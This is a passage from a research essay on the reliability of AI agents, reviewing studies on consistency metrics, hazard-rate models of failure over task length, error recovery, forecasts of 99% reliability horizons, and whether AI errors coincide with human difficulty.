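Hägele and colleagues concluded more broadly that future AI safety failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics first objected to the word "incoherence". Under this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model can be highly incoherent if its few mistakes vary. A skilled poker player who deliberately mixes strategies would also seem incoherent, though the variation is part of playing well.

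Critics also thought the conclusion went well beyond the experiments. They argued that coherence had stayed the same or improved in most comparisons by model size, but that the paper's summary emphasised the exceptions. The small models in the optimiser experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their errors revealed little about whether a very capable system would pursue the wrong goal. One critic suggested that longer reasoning might make more of the answer options seem plausible, in which case the link between reasoning length and incoherence would come from the questions rather than the models.

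Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the accompanying blog post had been hasty and sloppy in places, and took responsibility for it. He accepted that a broken model could count as coherent, but said the measure was meant to describe what failures look like, not how common they are. He also argued that trends measured across models predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He said the link with length was extremely robust and the link with intelligence was complex. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the link with intelligence "inconsistent".

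The critics are right that these results provide little evidence about superintelligent systems. The measure is more useful for predicting which checks will catch an AI's mistakes, because repeated attempts can expose variance but not bias. Even for that purpose, the measurements should be redone on current models, since the study's models date from 2025 or earlier.

Its results also seem to conflict with METR's finding that GPT-5 got the same result every time on most tasks of around two hours, which looks more like bias than variance. But METR records only success or failure, so an agent that fails a task every time could be making different mistakes on each attempt.

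### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues went further and tried to measure everything besides average accuracy that makes an agent dependable. They chose twelve measures in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each attempted every task five times.

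| Group | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same over identical runs | Low for results, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format or rewording | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success | Better calibration, mixed discrimination |
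| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the breaches are | Fewer breaches in recent models |

If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs at task *t*, its consistency of results over *T* tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04.

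The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate so that good average behaviour couldn't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. An earlier draft covering 14 models also found only modest gains, according to the team's newsletter post *New Paper*.

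The gap is real but probably smaller than the overall score suggests. Two of the three robustness measures had little room to improve because most models already scored near the maximum. The consistency score also penalises agents for reaching the right result by a different route or at a different cost, which many employers wouldn't mind.

The score for consistent results can fall as an agent gets better. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its runs at every task scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds on 90%, but one that succeeds on half scores zero. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

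One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. This answers the objection well for the models they tested, but less clearly for the newer GPT-6 models, which Bi and colleagues found became much more repeatable as they became more capable.

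### Predictions and possible counter-evidence

The different-failure view mainly predicts that average accuracy will be a poor guide to safe use. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their tasks. One always fails at jobs involving scanned invoices, so a business can send those jobs to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The other might fail at anything, so someone has to check all of its work. The view also predicts that the strangest failures can remain even when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%.

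Supporters of this view seldom say when AI will be ready for wider use. Schneier and Sanders recommend confining AI to decisions that suit its actual abilities, but give no date or error rate at which it should be given more of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before letting an agent work unsupervised, but propose no figures. Ord's half-life model, by contrast, gives dates that can be checked against what happens.

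The view that AI systems fail in ways people do not is hard to refute. Someone will always find an absurd answer among the billions that models give, and it will seem to confirm the view. A fair test has to compare how often AI systems and people make such errors, and whether ordinary checks catch them.

The view would be weaker if repeatability improved with capability in many kinds of work, as Bi and colleagues found in one kind. It would also be weaker if agents became as good as people at flagging the tasks they had probably failed, including long ones, or if reviewers caught as large a share of AI mistakes as of their colleagues' mistakes. If all three happened, an employer would lose little by treating an AI system like a person with the same error rate.

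The comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence. ConfidenceBench included only one volunteer, and neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Hägele and colleagues compared their AI results with human attempts at the same tasks. People also contradict themselves and make different mistakes on different days, and Hägele and colleagues describe being a "hot mess" as a common way for people to fail. To find out whether AI is less consistent than the people it might replace, researchers would need to have professionals repeat the same tasks, with enough time between attempts to forget their earlier answers.

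## Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

In Ord's half-life model, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. If the hazard rate falls instead, the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked successfully. But for the same 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard rate does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones, so the tasks it can complete with 99% reliability are shorter than the model predicts.

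Survival analysts usually test for this with the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the exponential:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale *s* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard rate, $\frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}$, changes over time. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if *k* = 0.6 and doubles if *k* = 2.

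### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. He took the idea from a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer at a thousand times the rate, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether the risk of failure in larger AI models likewise falls the longer they run.

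Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For METR's human contractors, *k* was about 0.37. Among the models, *k* had no relation to size. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but their hazard didn't fall any faster. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI systems keep making random errors throughout. He also warned that the data were thin, especially for early models that failed almost at once.

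These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that he was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He put the typical *k* for AI agents at about 0.6, with little change over the years.

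The table compares three workers with the same 50% horizon but different values of *k*.

| Task length | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (typical agent) | *k* = 0.37 (METR's contractors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower *k* is therefore neither better nor worse in itself. It helps on tasks far beyond the 50% horizon and hurts on tasks far below it. The 99% horizon is

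$$T_{99} = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

which is 1/69 of the 50% horizon at *k* = 1 but about 1/1,160 at *k* = 0.6. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% on tasks of 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes.

METR's own logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton found that the logistic fit seven language models better and the Weibull fit another seven better, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ at very high and very low ones. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to determine which curve fits better.

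A factor of 20 is probably too large for most current agents. If both curves pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the Weibull 99% horizon is about half the logistic one. A larger gap must come from how each curve fits the remaining tasks.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. But it badly underestimates how reliable people are on short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a *k* of 0.37, METR's contractors would fail 12% of one-minute tasks, far above the estimates of 0.5–1% for trivial tasks from human reliability research. Their 99% horizon would be about 0.06 seconds. These errors make the Weibull a poor basis for predicting how AI will do on short tasks.

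### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 looked like the first model with a human-like success curve. METR, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, reported a far longer 50% horizon than for earlier models but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed the gap to a flatter curve. In the crossing-point analysis, Opus 4.5's slope almost matched the human one. But the blogger who did that analysis noted in the follow-up discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, that the trend towards human-like slopes across all companies became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was included.

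Ord had also expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like *k*. Hamilton's updated fit instead gave it the *k* of an ordinary AI agent and a human-like scale. Ord said he was "pretty puzzled" and suggested that noise might explain the result.

Noise is probably most of the answer. A Weibull curve through METR's two published horizons would have a *k* of about 0.48, roughly halfway between the values for Ord's typical agent and the contractors. The uncertainty in the 50% horizon alone is enough to move *k* to either value. The data also don't fit a steadily falling curve. A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that some models, apparently including Claude models, did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours.

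The human-like slope also disappeared in later fits. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) refitted METR's run-level data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. On METR's newer task set, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical slopes of about −0.55 in the blogger's units, compared with about −0.38 for people.

### How mixing easy and hard tasks imitates a falling hazard

A success curve combines results from many different tasks, and this creates a more basic problem for Hamilton's interpretation. Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, are of a kind on which an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes. On the other half, its half-life is 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant in every task. The agent's overall success rate is

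$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.5^{\,t/10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,0.5^{\,t/1000}$$

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 49 minutes | 3% | 97% | 50% | 0.30% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93% | 47% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.07% |

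The overall success rate is 50% at about 49 minutes and 25% at 1,000 minutes. If the hazard were constant, with a 49-minute half-life, the success rate at 1,000 minutes would be below one in a million. The apparent hazard falls fiftyfold because the agent soon fails the hard tasks, so almost all of its remaining successes are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the 49-minute and 1,000-minute points has a *k* of 0.23, even though every task in the mixture has a constant hazard (*k* = 1).

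Survival analysts call this kind of unobserved difficulty "frailty", and demographers have known about its effect for decades. Zhao points out that Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 essay. The effect could also explain the low human *k*. Some contractors lacked expertise or gave up, and pooling them with competent colleagues would give a curve that drops early and then flattens, even if nobody recovered from any mistakes.

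Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve can reveal. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on task *i* is

$$p_i = e^{-Z_i (t/s)^k}$$

$Z_i$ is the task's frailty, which multiplies its hazard, and *k* now describes the hazard within a single task. Frailty can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for tasks of every length. Mixing tasks with different frailties can flatten the overall curve but can't steepen it. If the overall curve is a Weibull with a shape of 0.6, the *k* within tasks could therefore be 0.6 or any larger number, including 1 (a constant hazard) and 2 (a steeply rising one).

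METR's logistic curve has the same limitation, because its slope β is only a lower bound on *k*. The curve rules out a constant hazard only if β is above 1, which means that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and in that case it points to a rising hazard. It can't show that the hazard falls, so the argument that changed Ord's mind fails. Every model could have an estimated *k* significantly below 1 because every model attempted a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and a larger set of tasks wouldn't solve the problem.

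### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the two explanations, because the difficulty of the task stays the same. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that two runs both succeed is

$$p_i^2 = e^{-2Z_i(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z_i\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task of the same frailty but $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives Zhao's central formula:

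$$P(\text{two runs both succeed}) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long at *k* = 2 and 3.2 hours long at *k* = 0.6. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, two runs at 49 minutes both succeed 47% of the time, which is also the single-run success rate at 98 minutes, so the formula correctly gives *k* = 1. If all tasks were equally difficult, both runs would succeed 25% of the time.

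METR's repeated runs can supply the missing information. Zhao cites figures from Fithian's work showing that in 83% of the sets of runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results were therefore not unusual.

Zhao estimated *k* from pairs of runs in METR's two public releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The table shows the results for four leading models.

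| Model | *k* in the older release (95% range) | *k* in the newer release (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.6 (1.4–5.4) | 1.9 (1.2–3.5) |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 (2.1–8.5) | 2.2 (1.3–3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 (1.3–4.9) | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.7–26) | 1.9 (1.2–3.6) |

Taken literally, these figures would mean that the hazard rises within a task, the reverse of Hamilton's conclusion. The whole range for *k* lies above 1 for all five models in the older release with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, and for nine of the ten such models in the newer one. Zhao found no *k* reliably below 1 for any model in the main analyses. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper under review that independently obtained values above 1 after correcting for differences in difficulty.

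The evidence against a falling hazard is stronger than the evidence for a rising one. If runs launched together share a fault, such as a broken server, they agree more often than independent runs would, which pushes *k* up. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. All five models in the older release still had ranges for *k* above 1, but only three of the five with enough data in the newer release did. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models had a range above 1. The analysis also assumes that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length, which METR's data can't confirm.

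### The same steps inside a longer task

Using *k* to describe how the hazard changes within a task also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Nobody can check this from final results alone. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length and the estimate of *k* is too high, even if the hazard never rises during any task.

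Zhao tested the assumption with an arithmetic task that has a correct answer at every step. The model was given a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplied its current value by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such pairs, each task eight times.

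In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48, a drop of nearly 16 percentage points. Three more comparisons on the same model gave drops of 10 to 14 points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 32 points less often when the task had 96 steps. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one.

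The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and about half of the drop for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value, the error rate returned to about its short-task level. Dividing a task makes no difference in Ord's model. It helped a lot here, but only because Zhao supplied a correct intermediate result.

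The experiments also gave direct evidence that the hazard was higher in the second half of some tasks. If the hazard had been constant or falling in each 48-step task, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been at least the average across tasks of the squared chance of getting the first 24 right. It was 50 to 63 percentage points lower. But the experiments tested two small open models on mechanical arithmetic, and it is unknown whether METR's long tasks start out harder in the same way.

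### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard may rise because a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test had a less than 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake.

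Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong. They then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased.

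This experiment provides causal evidence, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the difficulty of the task stayed the same. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The effect is therefore a weak explanation for the failures of current agents, nearly all of which reason. Zhao's models also reasoned and still did worse in longer tasks, so seeing their own errors can't fully explain the decline.

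Real agent runs show a similar pattern, but the cause is less certain. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In software engineering, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Hard tasks produce more errors of every kind, so part of this gap must come from differences in difficulty, as with success curves.

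Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. Their success depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time, yet solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. When there was no visible sign of trouble, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

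Other recent tests found the same dependence on feedback. In *ReflectPO* (2026), agents running the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 19% of their wrong steps, and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors. Most of the agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, but they did much worse at remembering details over long periods when nothing prompted them.

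### How recovery affects survival

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the fault that caused each failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. They responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the fault. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

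In an example from another research team's data, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes every run where an agent recovered and succeeded. The absence of successful repairs is therefore weak evidence of how often agents recover in general. The annotator was also a language model, and no human team has yet checked its work. The finding that agents left useful evidence unread is more informative, because it shows that many of these failures were avoidable.

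The same paper includes a simple model of recovery, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails irreversibly with probability *b*. With *q* = 3% and *b* = 5%, increasing *r* from zero to 25% raises the chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 11% to 64%.

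Wang and colleagues chose these values for illustration, but the model can show how recovery affects different horizons. The table keeps *b* at 5% and adds a more careful agent that makes an error once in 1,000 clean steps.

| Chance of an error per clean step | Chance of recovery per contaminated step | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 43 steps | 4 steps |
| 3% | 25% | About 150 steps | 4 steps |
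| 0.1% | 0% | About 710 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.1% | 25% | About 4,200 steps | 63 steps |

Recovery more than triples the error-prone agent's 50% horizon but does not change its 99% horizon. An occasional error becomes irreversible before the agent can fix it, and even these few failures are too many for 99% reliability. Recovery lengthens both horizons for the careful agent, multiplying the 50% horizon by nearly six and the 99% horizon by less than three.

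In this model, the hazard starts at zero, rises as some runs become contaminated, and then levels off without ever falling. Better recovery lowers that final level. We should therefore not expect a falling hazard from a worker who is good at fixing mistakes, which removes another reason to read METR's human curve as evidence of better error correction.

### Recovery in people and the forecasts for 99%

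The evidence suggests that AI agents recover from their mistakes fairly often when they get a signal that they have made one, and seldom otherwise. People may well be better at recovering, which would fit the everyday observation that people improve with practice. Sinha and colleagues contrast that observation with their models' decline, but they didn't test people on their task, and none of the other step-by-step studies compared agents with people either. To find out, researchers would have to give people and agents the same tasks, plant the same errors and count how many each repaired.

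For forecasts, the shape of the overall success curve matters more than the hazard within each task, because an employer who gives an agent unfamiliar work is giving it a mix of easy and hard tasks. The lag between the 50% and 99% horizons depends on which curve is right.

| Success curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 22 months |
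| METR's logistic, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 1/207 | 28 months |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.7 | 1/423 | 31 months |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 1/1,160 | 37 months |
| A twentieth of the logistic figure, as Ord reports for the Weibull | 1/4,150 | 43 months |

If the hazard is constant, agents would do a four-hour software job with 99% reliability around November 2027. With a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, the date is early 2029. If developers extend the 50% horizon mainly by improving recovery, the 99% horizon will probably grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, so both dates will be too early.

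Differences in difficulty also help employers, who can find out which tasks an agent is able to do. By Zhao's formula, the chance that *r* runs of the same task all succeed is $S(r^{1/k}\,t)$. GPT-5 succeeds on half of all tasks at its 50% horizon. With the estimates from METR's newer release, the formula implies that if GPT-5 has completed a task of that length once, it will succeed again about 87% of the time. The chance rises to about 98% after ten successes in a row and to 99% after 28. METR ran each task far fewer than 28 times, so the last figure is an extrapolation. These figures apply only to repeating the same task, but a good deal of office work is close to that.

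## Do AI systems fail on the tasks that people find hard?

An employer can learn which tasks an agent handles by running each one several times, but a forecaster has to predict which tasks the agent will fail before anyone has tried it on them. Degraded-human models imply that human difficulty is a good guide, because an AI should fail most often on tasks that many people get wrong and almost never on tasks that nobody gets wrong. Different-failure models imply that human difficulty predicts AI failures poorly.

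METR's results partly support both sides. Its tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, a range of roughly 10,000 to one, and over that range human time is a good guide to AI success. GPT-5 succeeds on nearly all one-minute tasks and few 16-hour ones. But among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always passed about a third and always failed another third. Those tasks differ in human time by at most a factor of two, so something else must explain most of the difference in results.

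The time a task takes people is a worse guide to AI failure across different kinds of work. METR found that horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' perception was poor. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The link can disappear even within software. OpenAI found no correlation on the SWE-Lancer benchmark between a task's price and how often a model succeeded at it, although the price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. The METR researcher who pointed this out had no explanation for it.

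### Typical tasks and random tasks

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Jonas Moss dropped that assumption in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using item response theory, which educational testers have relied on since the 1960s to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its standard form, the chance that model *m* succeeds at task *i* is

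$$P_{mi} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big), \qquad b_i = c + d\log t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The constants *c* and *d* set how fast difficulty rises with the time $t_i$ that a person needs for the task. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is how much harder or easier the task is for AI than other tasks of the same length. This is the unobserved difficulty, or frailty, that can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

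With this term in the model, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of tasks picked at random. Suppose there are three tasks of each length: one of average difficulty, one easier by three units of log-odds, and one harder by three units.

| Chance on the average task | Chance on the easier task | Chance on the harder task | Success on a task picked at random |
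|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% | 65% |

At a 50% success rate, the gains on easier tasks and the losses on harder ones cancel out. At 80%, the easier task can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while the harder one lowers it by 63, so the agent needs shorter tasks to reach 80% overall.

METR published an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. Moss's two estimates differ so much because a sizable share of METR's tasks were as hard for the models as typical tasks about 22 times as long.

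An employer who gives an agent unfamiliar work should care about how it does on a randomly chosen task. Moss argued at first that METR's figures describe typical tasks and therefore overstate 80% horizons by about an order of magnitude. METR staff replied that they fit their curve to every run on every task, including unusually hard ones, which brings it closer to the random-task figure. Moss accepted that METR's method does not measure performance on typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model of this kind with the random-task definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

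The two models probably disagree because METR estimated how long some tasks take people instead of timing anyone on them. The statistician recalled hearing that, where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Moss's model treats errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would make the random-task horizon too short. Moss was right that the two definitions differ, but they probably differ by less than an order of magnitude.

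Even the full correction delays Moss's forecasts by less than two years. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the model predicts an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. With the two faster-growing trends Moss tried, the delay is 11 or 14 months.

### Measuring whether two workers fail on the same items

A more direct test is to give people and an AI the same items and see which ones each gets wrong. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate workers agree on most items just by both being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they called error consistency. If two workers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ make errors independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

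$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe, $c_{obs}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Kappa is 0 when a person and an AI agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same tasks. If each gets 80 of the same 100 tasks right, the agreement expected by chance is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa depends on how many failures they share.

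| Tasks both fail | Tasks both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa | AI's failure rate on tasks the person fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 | 0% |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 | 20% |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

When each worker fails the same share *q* of all items, the last column equals $q + \kappa(1-q)$. Kappa then directly measures how strongly a person's failure predicts the AI's.

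Kappa can't reach 1 when accuracies differ, even if the failures overlap as much as possible. An AI that fails only ten tasks, all of them among the person's 20, is perfectly consistent with human error at a lower rate, yet its kappa is only 0.62. Two people don't reach a kappa of 1 either, so it is fair to compare an AI's kappa with the kappa between two people.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the image-recognition networks of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car or dog. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. If people and ResNet-50 each failed on 10% of items, ResNet-50 would fail on 16% of the items that a given person failed, and a second person would fail on 40%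 of them. On these pictures, the errors of AlexNet, from 2012, were as human-like as those of its more accurate successors. The networks' errors closely resembled one another's, which matters when one AI checks another.

These results are now out of date. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models, on images unlike those in the models' training data. The best recent comparison is *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest kappa between a model and people was about 0.4. A single participant's kappa with the majority of the others was 0.63 when participants read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. If people and the model each failed on 10% of items, the model would fail on 46% of the items that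 people fail, and another person would fail on 67%.

The images and questions have changed since 2020, so these numbers can't be used to measure an exact trend. But current vision models' errors clearly overlap with people's more than chance would predict, though less than people's errors overlap with each other's. Models that process the image and the question together, as current chatbots do, tended to miss the same questions as people who had time to look. This pattern was clearest among the more accurate models, which supports the degraded-human view.

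Kang and colleagues also found that people's accuracy depended on how they were tested. People got 81% of the questions right when they had unlimited time and saw the question in advance, but 67% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat the people who had unlimited time. Participants who had only a glimpse also agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.37, so the human baseline for error consistency depends on the test conditions too.

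Some of the remaining differences also come from the test. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these came from three benchmarks that made up only 30% of the questions. Kang and colleagues suggest that people could not make out small details in large images on a fixed-size screen. People might have missed fewer of these questions if they had been able to zoom in.

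### Human difficulty and exam questions

Studies of language models seem to disagree on this question. The largest study to find that models struggle with the same tasks as people is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reordering a list of drugs. To measure difficulty, they asked people how likely a person would be to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35 out of 100, while unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97. Models got fewer answers right as the difficulty for people rose, and the correlations were high almost everywhere.

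On school and university exams, the link between what people find hard and what AI systems find hard is much weaker. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation in most datasets between how hard questions were for language models and several human measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, some correlations were negative. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models gave to correct answers with pupils' results on US national tests. The correlations were mostly low, and on some fourth-grade history questions models were more confident where pupils did worse.

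Newer findings are more mixed. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human ordering of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. The paper also cites a study of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for people.

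*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, found that disagreement between human markers did not reliably predict how well a model would do. According to the paper, people disagree when a marking scheme is vague, while models often have trouble with children's spelling. Disagreement between markers is not quite the same as difficulty, but a school that had people review only the questions its teachers disagreed about would miss many of the AI's errors.

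Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from differences in the range of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' addition problems ranged from one digit to 100, and METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. Questions on one exam are much closer in difficulty, so their ranking depends more on whatever makes a question hard for an AI in particular. The measures of difficulty also differ, and an expert's label of "easy" or "hard" may be a poor predictor even of how often people fail. Human difficulty therefore seems good enough to separate trivial tasks from very hard ones of the same kind, but it is unlikely to help an employer predict which of two ordinary assignments an agent will get wrong.

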